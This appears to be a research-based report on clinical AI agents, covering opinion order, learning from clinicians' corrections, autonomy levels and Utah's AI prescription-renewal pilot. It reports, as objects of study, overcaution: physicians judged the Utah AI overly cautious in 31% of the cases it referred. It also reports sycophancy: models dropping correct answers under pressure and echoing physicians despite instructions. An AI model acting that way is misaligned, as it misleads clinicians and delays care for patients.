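Training has a much larger effect, but it can make a model too rigid. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of a stronger model defending correct answers under pressure, and the share of correct answers it abandoned fell to 0.16%. But models trained this way accepted valid evidence that an answer was wrong only 59.7% of the time. Models trained with a rival method accepted 98.0% of valid corrections, but gave way so often to pressure without evidence that they behaved correctly in only 35.7% of cases overall, compared with 90.0% for the more rigid models.

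The overall score favours agents that stick to their first answer, because most first answers in the test were right and the score weights both mistakes equally. A hospital might weight them differently, because a patient could come to more harm if the agent refuses to accept that a troponin was raised than if it wrongly drops a suspicion of muscle pain. A vendor that reports only how well its model resists pressure leaves out how often it rejects valid corrections, so the hospital should ask for both rates.

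Training on medical text also helped. In Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment, MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations when the simulated patient proposed a close but wrong disease, compared with 79.2% for the general model it was based on. The evidence on extended reasoning is less clear. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, withstood pressure better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in Xiao and colleagues' test. But *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models sometimes used their reasoning to justify an authority's wrong suggestion.

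A third approach makes each revision depend on evidence. Zeng and Zhang let the earlier assessment influence the new estimate only when the patient's measurements had moved in the same direction. Among estimates whose accuracy this influence changed, the share made worse fell from 60.4% to 46.9%. However, the rule allowed the influence in only 5.6% of predictions, and on average the estimates were no more accurate than those made afresh each time.

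These results favour recalculating the differential from the facts. When the clinician corrects something, the software can give the model the updated facts without the old differential, then compare the new differential with the old one to show what changed. The agent checks any facts in the clinician's explanation against the record, then adds her opinion as a separate piece of evidence.

The agent can acknowledge the clinician's point without giving up its own. Kim and colleagues noticed that models that held their positions tended to answer in a "Yes, but" pattern, while those that gave way tended toward "Yes, and". For the woman with chest pain, the agent might write: "Her reflux does make a heart problem less likely, but the risk is still 3.4%, and she hasn't had an ECG."

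### Who should give an opinion first

A clinician and an agent may agree too easily if either sees the other's answer before forming its own. Everett and colleagues tested both orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The agent was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. One group of 27 physicians saw the agent's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first used conventional resources such as medical references and Google, then pasted their answers into the agent along with the case.

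The agent then drew up a table of the candidate diagnoses, showing who had proposed each one and the evidence for and against it. For the woman with chest pain, such a table might look like this:

| Diagnosis | Proposed by | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | Both | Burning pain, years of reflux | Possible link with effort |
| Muscle or rib pain | Agent | Common cause of chest pain | Nobody has pressed on her chest |
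| Acute coronary syndrome | Agent | Age 55, possible link with effort | Clinician judges the pain non-cardiac |

Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The scores covered the differential, the reasoning, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Agent's opinion second | 82% |
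| Agent's opinion first | 85% |
| Agent alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the agent than with conventional resources, whether it went first or second. They scored 3.0 percentage points higher when it went first than when it went second, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.7 to 7.6) includes zero. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the agent's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), so the order may matter most for the decisions that affect the patient. When the agent went second, these scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physician read its opinion.

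The trial couldn't isolate the effect of the comparison table. No group used the agent without the table, the agent failed to show it in 10% of the cases where it gave its opinion after the physician, and physicians who saw the agent's opinion first could skip it. An earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4, which suggests that the new design helped, but the physicians in that trial had less experience with AI, which could also explain the difference.

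Going second also affected the agent. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, compared with 3% when it hadn't, despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. Some of that agreement may have been justified, but a second opinion that repeats the first is less likely to catch a mistake. Because instructions alone don't keep the agent's opinion independent, the software has to withhold the clinician's view at first.

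It is harder to decide whether the clinician should also commit first. Committing early protects her judgement from the agent's errors and gives the hospital the record it needs to measure over-reliance. But it may make her reluctant to change her mind. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment gave their own answers first and mostly kept them, even when the answers were wrong.

Among physicians who followed the instructions, those who answered first also spent 92 seconds longer on each case. At that rate, a clinician seeing 30 patients a day would spend an extra 46 minutes.

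The better scores when the agent went first may not carry over to other settings. The agent alone outscored the unaided physicians by 12 points, so moving toward its answer usually helped. Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately add errors to its advice, and physicians who see a confident wrong answer first might do worse than those who have already written down a correct one. The more often the agent is wrong on a kind of case, the stronger the argument for having clinicians record their own answer before seeing the agent's.

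A reasonable compromise is to ask the clinician to commit to a judgement only when it could change the plan, and to keep the request short. Before opening the agent's analysis of the woman with chest pain, the clinician could enter the diagnosis she thinks most likely and the one she most wants to exclude. If the agent has found a danger that needs action within minutes, it should skip this step and show the warning immediately.

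Clinicians may tolerate disagreement from an AI system better than designers fear. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians using a system that displayed a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. When the system disagreed with them and showed plausible evidence, they often reconsidered the case without losing trust in the system. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively to challenge the system's logic, while junior clinicians used the system to organise their own analysis. Junior clinicians may therefore gain more from writing down their own view before seeing the system's, since they are less likely to question what it shows.

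## Learning from clinicians' corrections over time

When the clinician strikes out the ECG and troponin test for the woman with chest pain, the agent has to respond for that patient, and the hospital and vendor have to decide whether the correction should change what the agent proposes for the next patient. Clinicians correct agents as part of their ordinary work, so developers get expert feedback without paying for it. But many corrections don't show that the agent was wrong, and many errors go uncorrected.

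### What to collect

An agent's software can collect edits, reasons for overrides, ratings and later outcomes. An edit is the difference between the agent's draft and the version the clinician signs. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that a changed recommendation is more informative than a rejected one. If the clinician changes "ECG and troponin today" to "ECG today", the developer can see what she wanted and how close the agent came, whereas if she deletes the whole line, the developer learns only that she didn't want it.

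A log of acceptances and rejections also misses advice that clinicians use in part. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (*Over-Relying on Reliance*, 2025) point out that even a wrong diagnosis can prompt a useful test. A clinician might reject acute coronary syndrome as a diagnosis but order an ECG because the agent mentioned it. The log would show a rejection, although the advice had changed the patient's care. Ratings have a similar weakness, because a thumbs-down doesn't show which part of the output was wrong.

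An override is much more useful when the clinician gives a reason for it. Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons, and each calls for a different change. The examples here come from the running case.

| Why the clinician cancelled the tests | Kind of override | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| She did an ECG this morning and hasn't recorded it | Context | The information the agent receives |
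| She has the same facts and judges the pain non-cardiac | Judgement | The agent's recommendations |
| Nobody is free to do the ECG until tomorrow | Workflow | Nothing in the agent's medical advice |
| The clinic sends all chest pain to the emergency department | Protocol | The agent's local rules |
| She isn't confident reading an ECG | Capability | The support the clinician gets |

Four of these could be buttons beside the deleted order. Few clinicians would click a button to admit they lack a skill, so Singh and colleagues propose inferring skill gaps from each clinician's pattern of overrides.

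Hospitals have long recorded overrides of older medication alerts, mainly to judge the alerts. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study. Rates that high suggest many alerts were unhelpful, but they don't show how many overrides were appropriate. Researchers had to review patients' records to find that out, and they used the results to audit or reduce overrides, not to train the software.

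### Why an edit is not a label of error

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong. Clinicians fix 24 of the 40 but also spoil 19 of the 960 correct ones. (The counts are invented and leave out harmless rewording.)

| | Clinician changed it | Clinician left it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent was wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Agent was right | 19 | 941 | 960 |
| Total | 43 | 957 | 1,000 |

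Only 24 of the clinicians' 43 changes (56%) were to outputs that were wrong. Learning from the other 19 would teach the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and clinicians left another 16 errors unchanged. These problems don't show up in the totals, because clinicians changed 4.3% of the outputs and the agent was wrong in 4.0%, so the rate of changes looks like an excellent estimate of the error rate.

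Training on the signed versions would not help much either, because they contain 35 errors (16 + 19), only five fewer than the agent's own drafts. This example is invented, but Google found the same problem when it tested g-AMIE, a diagnostic agent whose drafts physicians review. The physicians' edits often failed to improve the diagnoses.

Even a correct edit can be a bad training example if it adds information that was missing from the model's input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 US visits in which software had drafted part of the clinical note from the conversation. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The clinician may have added a blood result or something a colleague told her. If she adds "pain eased after an antacid" and the input did not include that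 fact, training on her note teaches the model to invent such details.

### What happened when models trained on edits

Jeong and colleagues tested for this danger in summaries of hospital stays. Real edits are confidential, so they simulated them. Three small open models drafted summaries for 5,821 admissions in a public research database. GPT-5.5 then revised each draft to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient. They trained each model on the revised versions of its own drafts and compared it with the original model.

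| Model | Match with the clinician's terms (0–1) | Factual accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, the summaries looked more like a clinician's but contained more claims that the patient's notes didn't support. A developer who checked only the first column would have seen all three models improve and missed the increase in unsupported claims.

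To fix this, the researchers undid the unsupported edits before training. GPT-5.5 split each revision into single changes and compared them with the patient's notes, and the researchers kept only those that the notes supported. Models trained on the filtered edits still moved closer to the clinicians' summaries, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten admissions. They judged the untrained model more faithful to the notes than the model trained on raw edits in eight admissions, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine.

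The test covered only ten admissions, and simulated edits may be cleaner than a hurried clinician's. The filter also makes mistakes. Its judgments about whether the notes supported a change matched clinicians' judgments 78% of the time on a sample of 150 changes to Gemma's drafts. Some of the edits the filter removed may have been sound, because the database doesn't hold every note the clinicians had.

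A clinician's explanation can sometimes fix a problem that thousands of edits can't, because merely correcting an answer shows that it was wrong but not why. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes software for spotting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The model had partly learned to look for chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition, so it could do well on images of patients who had already been diagnosed. Clinicians knew about this shortcut, and a coding agent rebuilt the model to avoid it. The correlation between drains and the model's output fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no part.

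### Checking which corrections were right

A hospital can have a second clinician review clinicians' corrections before using them to train the agent. The reviewer should see the case and both the original and corrected versions, without knowing which is the agent's. Otherwise, the reviewer may approve a mistake because they trust the colleague or the agent who made it.

Reading only the 43 changed outputs would miss the 16 errors that clinicians accepted, so the sample has to include unchanged outputs too, mixed in so that the reader can't tell which were accepted. A random 200 of the 957 unchanged outputs would contain about three errors. If the readers found exactly three, the hospital would estimate 14 errors among all 957, but the true number could plausibly be from 3 to 41. The hospital can narrow that range by combining several months of samples. It can also sample more heavily from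 dangerous decisions, such as treating chest pain at home.

This work is slow. In one part of Jeong and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners took 22.5 hours to make 75 judgements of edits to hospital summaries, or 18 minutes per judgement. At that pace, having two readers check each of 243 outputs would take about 146 hours in total. Shorter outputs should take less time, but few hospitals could check everything this way.

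Later outcomes can show errors that every reader missed, but they're easy to misread. If the clinician cancels the woman's tests and she is well a month later, that is weak evidence that cancelling was right, because about 90 of 100 such patients had no coronary syndrome to begin with. Comparing patients whose tests were cancelled with those who were tested can also mislead, because clinicians tend to cancel tests for patients who look well, and those patients would do better anyway.

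Singh and colleagues therefore call for methods that compare patients with similar risks. They also warn that outcomes go missing when patients seek care elsewhere. If the woman has a heart attack and goes to another hospital, the first hospital may record her case as a success.

### Four ways to change the agent

Once the hospital trusts a correction, the vendor or hospital can apply it in several ways. The speeds in the table are rough.

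| Route | Speed | Reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for one clinician | The next case | That clinician's patients | Delete the entry |
| New instructions or retrieved examples | Hours to days | Every case the instruction covers or the example resembles | Restore the old text or delete the example |
| Changed threshold | Minutes, once approved | Every patient whose risk lies between the old and new limits | Restore the old number |
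| Retraining | Weeks to months | Potentially everything the model does | Go back to the previous model, losing its other improvements |

Undoing a change affects only future patients. If a mistaken threshold has sent people home, somebody has to find and call them.

The agent's memory of an individual clinician should store preferences about presentation, such as putting the plan before the history, but not medical rules. If it remembered "this clinician doesn't want an ECG for patients with reflux", it would stop proposing the test to her for all such patients, including the one in ten who has a coronary syndrome. Facts about a patient belong in that patient's record, where every clinician can see them. The clinician should be able to read and delete what the agent remembers about her, and the agent shouldn't apply her preferences when the duty doctor takes over.

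It's hard for software to tell personal preferences from general improvements. Shortening a note or making a diagnosis sound less certain can be one clinician's style or a real improvement. Jeong and colleagues' software matched experts' judgments on this in only 13 of 25 cases, and the three experts on each case agreed with one another in 16. Removing edits the software labelled personal also made two of the three models match the clinicians' summaries less closely. A developer could instead ask the clinician, "Do this only for you, or suggest it for everyone?" and send the suggestions to a reviewer.

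With retrieved examples, the agent searches for similar past cases and reads how clinicians corrected them before it answers. This is quick, and a reviewer can see which example influenced the answer. But if the hospital saved all 43 changes from the table without review, 19 of the examples would be wrong, and the agent could repeat one of those mistakes for every similar patient.

Changing a threshold doesn't improve the agent's estimates, but it changes which patients see a clinician, so the reason for a threshold needs as much checking as the number. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, the coding agent wrote a user guide for its X-ray software, in which it justified the threshold on the grounds that missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm. That reason supports a more sensitive setting, because the software missed about 40% of collapsed lungs at that threshold.

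Retraining can apply many corrections at once, but developers can't see individual corrections in the trained model or delete a bad one the way they can delete an example. They should therefore record which edits went into each version and test each new version on a fixed set of cases, including dangerous diseases that rarely appear in clinicians' corrections. The hospital also has to recalibrate the confidence figures for each new version.

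### Feedback loops

An agent that learns from clinicians also influences them, so they may accept its mistakes and appear to approve of them. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. If the training system counted each acceptance as evidence that the recommendation was right, clinicians who rarely check recommendations would have the most influence on what the agent learns.

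The usual measurements can make this look like progress. Suppose the clinicians in the earlier example grow used to the agent and fix only 12 of its 40 errors, while still making 19 correct outputs wrong. The agent seems to have improved because the number of changes falls from 43 to 31, but its accuracy is the same and the errors in the signed versions have risen from 35 to 47.

#### When local habits become medical advice

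Clinicians' corrections can also train the agent to stop giving good advice. Singh and colleagues describe a heart failure drug that guidelines recommend but many primary care clinicians have never prescribed. If 35 of 50 clinicians decline to start it because they lack the experience, a simple training system treats the recommendation as bad and stops making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

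Their solution is to give more weight to clinicians skilled in that kind of treatment. Suppose the 15 who accept the recommendation count fully and the 35 who decline count for 0.2 each. The weighted vote is then 15 to 7 in favour of the drug. If the 35 count for 0.5 each, the vote is 17.5 to 15 against it. The result therefore depends on how well the system estimates skill.

That estimate is partly circular because the system rates clinicians as more skilled when its current model predicts their choices well. A good clinician who often disagrees with the agent could therefore get a low rating. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose rejecting any model whose preferred actions are associated with worse patient outcomes. Skilled clinicians may also share a bad habit, which the weighting would strengthen. The framework comes from a company, Altitude, which has not yet reported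 test results.

The framework also makes the value of a recommendation depend on how the organisation is paid. Singh and colleagues argue that contracts rewarding good outcomes give better training data than those paying per visit, which reward unnecessary referrals. Even if they are right, two patients with the same disease could get different advice because of their insurance. A safer design would keep payment out of the agent's estimate of what is best for the patient and record it separately as a reason clinicians chose something else.

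Once an agent stops making a recommendation, clinicians can no longer show that it was right. Suppose clinicians at a small clinic keep cancelling same-day ECGs because the nearest machine is across town. If the agent learns to propose fewer ECGs, the override rate falls and clinicians appear to agree with it. Patients with a missed coronary syndrome later arrive at an emergency department, but no record links them to the ECG that the agent didn't propose. Detecting this problem requires tracking which recommendations have become rarer, comparing them with guidelines, and continuing to test the agent on cases where the missing recommendation would be correct.

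#### When one clinician teaches everyone

A few clinicians who edit often can dominate the training data. If one clinician rewrites all 100 of her notes and ten colleagues edit five each, she supplies two-thirds of the edits. Retraining would then push everyone's notes toward her style, and perhaps toward her medical habits. The developer can limit how much each clinician contributes and require support from several clinicians before a correction changes the shared agent. Neither measure helps when the whole department has the same habit, so the reviewers should include someone from another hospital.

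### Changing the agent after approval

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Having to apply separately for each update would make frequent retraining impractical. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer seek permission for specified changes in advance, when it applies to sell the device. These rules cover only software that counts as a device, and US law excludes some decision-support software that lets clinicians check the basis for its recommendations.

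The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For the chest-pain agent, an invented plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain every three months on corrections that two readers have confirmed |
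| Modification protocol | Release the new version only if it misses no more coronary syndromes than the old one on a separate set of cases |
| Impact assessment | Main risk: learning one hospital's habits. Safeguards: a limit on edits per clinician, test cases from other hospitals, return to the old version if misses rise |

A plan can cover automatic or manual updates and changes for all users or for one site, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The manufacturer has to carry out the changes exactly as planned, and any change outside the plan still needs a new application. If the plan required two readers and the vendor trained on raw edits to save time, the vendor would have departed from the plan.

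The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives more detail on what the agency expects. It recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "improve the agent using clinicians' feedback" would be too vague. A plan for local changes should explain which local conditions justify them. Test cases should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Otherwise, a model trained on clinicians' edits could be tested on edits by the same clinicians and score well just by copying their habits.

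The 2024 text also allows for devices that update themselves, but suggests limiting how far they can change. In November 2024, however, an FDA official said the agency had authorised change control plans but no device that adapts on its own, Healthcare Dive reported.

These plans suit scheduled retraining better than an agent built on another company's language model, because the supplier can change that model without the vendor doing anything. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises a discussion paper on such products that the agency published in August 2026. The discussion paper's options for controlling changes range from recording them in the manufacturer's quality system to getting permission before each one. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect changes in a supplier's model, and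 whether regular retesting and clinician review of sampled outputs could catch a decline in performance.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that existing rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change to trigger them. Lenz also doubts that the agency will readily accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because it has been reluctant to do so in the past.

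The discussion paper doesn't change any rules. FDA's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as a request for early comments, and the comment period closed on October 19, 2026. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for regulators who want to introduce them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

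In the meantime, a hospital can use its contract to require that the vendor give notice before changing the model, the instructions or a threshold, allow time to rerun the hospital's own test cases, and provide a way to return to the previous version. The hospital should also ask whether the vendor will use its clinicians' edits to train the agent that other hospitals use, and whether other hospitals' edits will be used to train its own.

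## Setting how much the agent may do on its own

After a hospital chooses its risk thresholds, it still has to decide what the agent may do when a patient's risk is below them. If the coronary risk of the woman with chest pain drops below the threshold, the agent could tell her to treat the pain at home, or it could draft that message and wait for a clinician to approve it. The hospital has to make the same choice for every action the agent can take, from searching a record to changing a dose.

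### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale with five levels.

| Level | What the agent does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Supplies information | Interprets it |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends something | Decides and acts |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to carry out | Approves it for this patient first |
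| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits | Doesn't approve each case |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts as it goes | Doesn't approve each case |

At A2, the agent starts to prepare actions that software can carry out, such as a completed order. From this level on, Liu and Liu require sign-off, meaning a clinician's explicit approval of one output before it takes effect. At A3, the agent no longer needs sign-off for each patient.

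The step from A1 to A2 adds risk even though a clinician decides in both. A recommendation at A1 has no effect if she ignores it, but she can put an order prepared at A2 into effect with one careless click.

Each level on this scale applies to a specific task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels at once. The five actions below come from the running case.

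| Action | Level |
|---|---|
| Find the woman's earlier ECGs and display them | A0 |
| Recommend an ECG and a troponin test today | A1 |
| Fill in the order for both tests, ready for the clinician to release | A2 |
| Ask the woman whether the pain comes on with effort, without approval | A3 |
| Tell her to treat the pain at home as reflux, without approval | A3 |

The level doesn't measure danger, since the last two actions have the same level but one risks a wasted question and the other a missed heart attack. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise treats clinical risk as partly independent of autonomy, because risk also depends on the patient and on whether the clinician can reverse the action. None of the five actions reaches A4, where an agent might adjust her reflux treatment for months, choosing each dose and check-up itself.

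The workflow can change the level even if the agent stays the same. If the hospital's software released unsigned orders automatically at noon, the third action would move from A2 to A3.

#### Other scales

*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* summarises Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which long predates clinical agents. The scale runs from full human control to a machine that acts without informing anyone. At level 6, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.

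Two newer scales come from organisations that influence what US hospitals buy and how they bill. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, published four levels of autonomous prescribing after a workshop in November 2025. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing, and its guide to those codes divides autonomous AI into three classes, which match PHTI's levels only roughly.

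| Liu and Liu | PHTI, with blood pressure treatment as the example | AMA classes of autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| A0 to A2 | 1: displays trends. 2: recommends a change that a clinician must approve | I: offers options that a clinician must put into effect |
| A3 | 3: tells patients to change their dose, and clinicians step in only if readings cross a safety limit | II: starts an action, with an alert and a chance to override it |
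| A3 or A4 | 4: starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight | III: starts an action, and a clinician must take the initiative to contest it |

The word "autonomous" can therefore mislead a buyer. In the AMA's class I, the software reaches its conclusion without a clinician, but nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts. Whatever the label, a hospital can ask the vendor what happens if nobody responds. The agent is at A3 or above if the action goes ahead anyway, and at A2 or below if it waits.

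### Choosing a starting level

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital can decide how much an agent may do on its own. The hospital first splits the workflow into tasks and gives each a provisional tier, based on its risk, how easily someone can verify the result, how urgent it is and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. It then requires closer review if an error could be severe or irreversible, or if the agent is uncertain. Finally, it names who may act on the output and who must supervise. High-stakes judgements that are hard to verify stay with a physician.

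For the woman with chest pain, the questions about severity, reversibility and detection might give these results. (The levels are illustrative.)

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the hospital undo it? | Would anybody notice? | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about effort | A wasted question | Mostly | Yes, from her reply | A3 |
| Order an ECG and troponin | An unnecessary visit | Yes, until she comes in | Yes, when the results arrive | A2, with A3 possible later |
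| Renew her reflux tablets | A delayed diagnosis if the pain isn't reflux | Partly | Only if somebody asks about new symptoms | A2, with A3 possible later |
| Tell her to stay at home | A missed heart attack | No | Perhaps only when she collapses | A2 |

Detection is the easiest of these to overlook. A clinician will see the normal result of an unnecessary ECG in the record, but nothing there shows that the agent should have ordered an ECG and didn't. A cautious hospital would therefore let the agent add a test on its own before letting it cancel or withhold one. The freedom to add tests still needs a limit, because an agent that ordered an ECG for everyone with heartburn would delay ECGs for the patients who need them.

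The timing of sign-off also matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before an irreversible or high-consequence action, rather than as a nominal final review. If the clinician reads the message to the woman an hour after the agent sent it, the clinician can correct the record but may be too late to help the woman.

#### Evidence from the same site

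The hospital also needs evidence that the agent performs the action well with the hospital's own patients. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system's competence along eight dimensions, including the condition, the care setting, the task and the system's authority. It concludes that success in one combination of these dimensions is minimal evidence of how the system will perform in another.

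That conclusion follows from their framework but is probably too strong as a general rule, since an agent that fails in five emergency departments is unlikely to succeed in a sixth. However, they also cite an analysis in which fewer than 6% of radiology AI models kept their original performance on outside data. A hospital could reasonably use other hospitals' results to decide whether to try the agent at A2, and local results to decide whether to allow A3.

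Reviewers then need a baseline to compare the agent with. Participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that it should be the care patients actually receive, because only about half receive care that follows guidelines and some receive none. This baseline is fair to a clinic where patients would otherwise wait three weeks. It could also justify a worse agent for patients who already get the worst care, which is a reason to set a minimum standard of safety everywhere. The participants supported such minimums but disagreed about whether to start with low-risk patients or with those who have the most to gain.

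### Raising the level

If clinicians have reviewed 300 of the agent's decisions at A2 and found no serious errors, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1%. An agent with a 1% chance of a serious error on each decision would have about a 5% chance of making none in 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n independent cases without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is approximately

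3 ÷ n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error. After one serious error, the hospital would need about 475 cases instead of 300 to keep the upper limit at 1%.

To estimate how often the agent misses a coronary syndrome, a hospital should use the number of patients who have one as n. Suppose the 300 cases are patients with chest pain, of whom 30 have a coronary syndrome, and the agent missed none. The rate of missed cases among all patients is then probably below 3/300, or 1%, but among patients who have the disease it could be as high as 3/30, or 10%.

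The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. In the earlier invented example about learning from corrections, clinicians fixed only 24 of 40 errors, or 60%. If reviewers catch the same share here, finding no errors in 300 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 3 ÷ (0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%. Following up the patients would help find errors the reviewers missed, since a missed coronary syndrome often becomes obvious later.

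Before the review begins, the hospital should write down the action, the highest acceptable error rate and the number of cases to review. Otherwise, it can stop counting just after a run of good results. Success should raise the agent's level of autonomy only for that action, because safely ordering 3,000 ECGs doesn't show that the agent can safely tell patients to stay at home.

### Lowering the level or suspending the agent

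Liu and Liu propose that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that supported it fail. A hospital could turn this into a list of triggers.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or its instructions | Return to A2 until the agent passes the hospital's test cases |
| Stated confidence no longer matches accuracy | Return to A2 and recalibrate |
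| A reviewer finds one serious error | Pause that action the same day and investigate |
| Outcome data stop arriving | Return to A2, because nobody can see new errors |
| No clinician is free to take hand-overs | Stop taking new cases and direct patients to another service |

A pause after one serious error has to be short if the error turns out to be isolated. Suppose the hospital accepts a serious error rate of 0.1% and the agent decides 500 cases a month. Even if the agent meets that standard, it will make at least one serious error in about 39% of months. A longer suspension could require two errors in a month, which would happen in about 9% of months at the accepted rate but in 96% if the rate had risen to 1%. (These figures assume that every error comes to light.)

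Suspending the agent also requires enough staff to take over its cases. With the 5% coronary limit used earlier, the agent asked about effort and then treated 740 of every 1,000 patients at home. At 50 such patients a day, returning the decision to A2 would send clinicians 37 more cases daily. If the hospital has already cut the posts that handled these cases, managers will be reluctant to suspend the agent when they should.

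### Utah's prescription renewals

The US state of Utah has tried to raise an agent's autonomy in stages. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change the treatment or renew controlled substances.

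The patient first proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug still works. It passes the case to a physician if the answers conflict, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

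| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

On Liu and Liu's scale, phase one is A2 and both later phases are A3. The largest increase in authority therefore comes at the start of phase two, when patients can receive their medicine before anyone has checked the decision. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 250 patients, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious error rate would be about 1.2%, by the rule of three (3/250).

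Phase three would detect problems slowly. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians reviewed 50 of them, and the AI made serious errors in 1% of renewals, about 60% of the monthly samples would contain no serious errors.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold the AI must reach. The state can suspend the pilot by ending the agreement at any time and for any reason, but there is no fixed rule for when to use this power.

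The agreement also applies the same phases to every drug on its list. The list includes omeprazole for reflux, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide for irregular heartbeats. A mistaken renewal of any of the last three could do much more harm. The state could move omeprazole to phase two before the blood thinners. Omeprazole still carries some risk, because if the woman with chest pain asked for more of it and didn't mention the stairs, the AI could renew a treatment for the wrong disease.

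#### Results so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, after five months, the AI had recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They judged the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on.

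A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure is biased upward because only the questioned renewals got a second review, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. In the first physicians' judgement, six or seven of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal without information the physicians wanted.

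The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small, although the state has started an independent review. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. In its own analyses, Doctronic used a published framework and rated the disagreements between physicians and the AI as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

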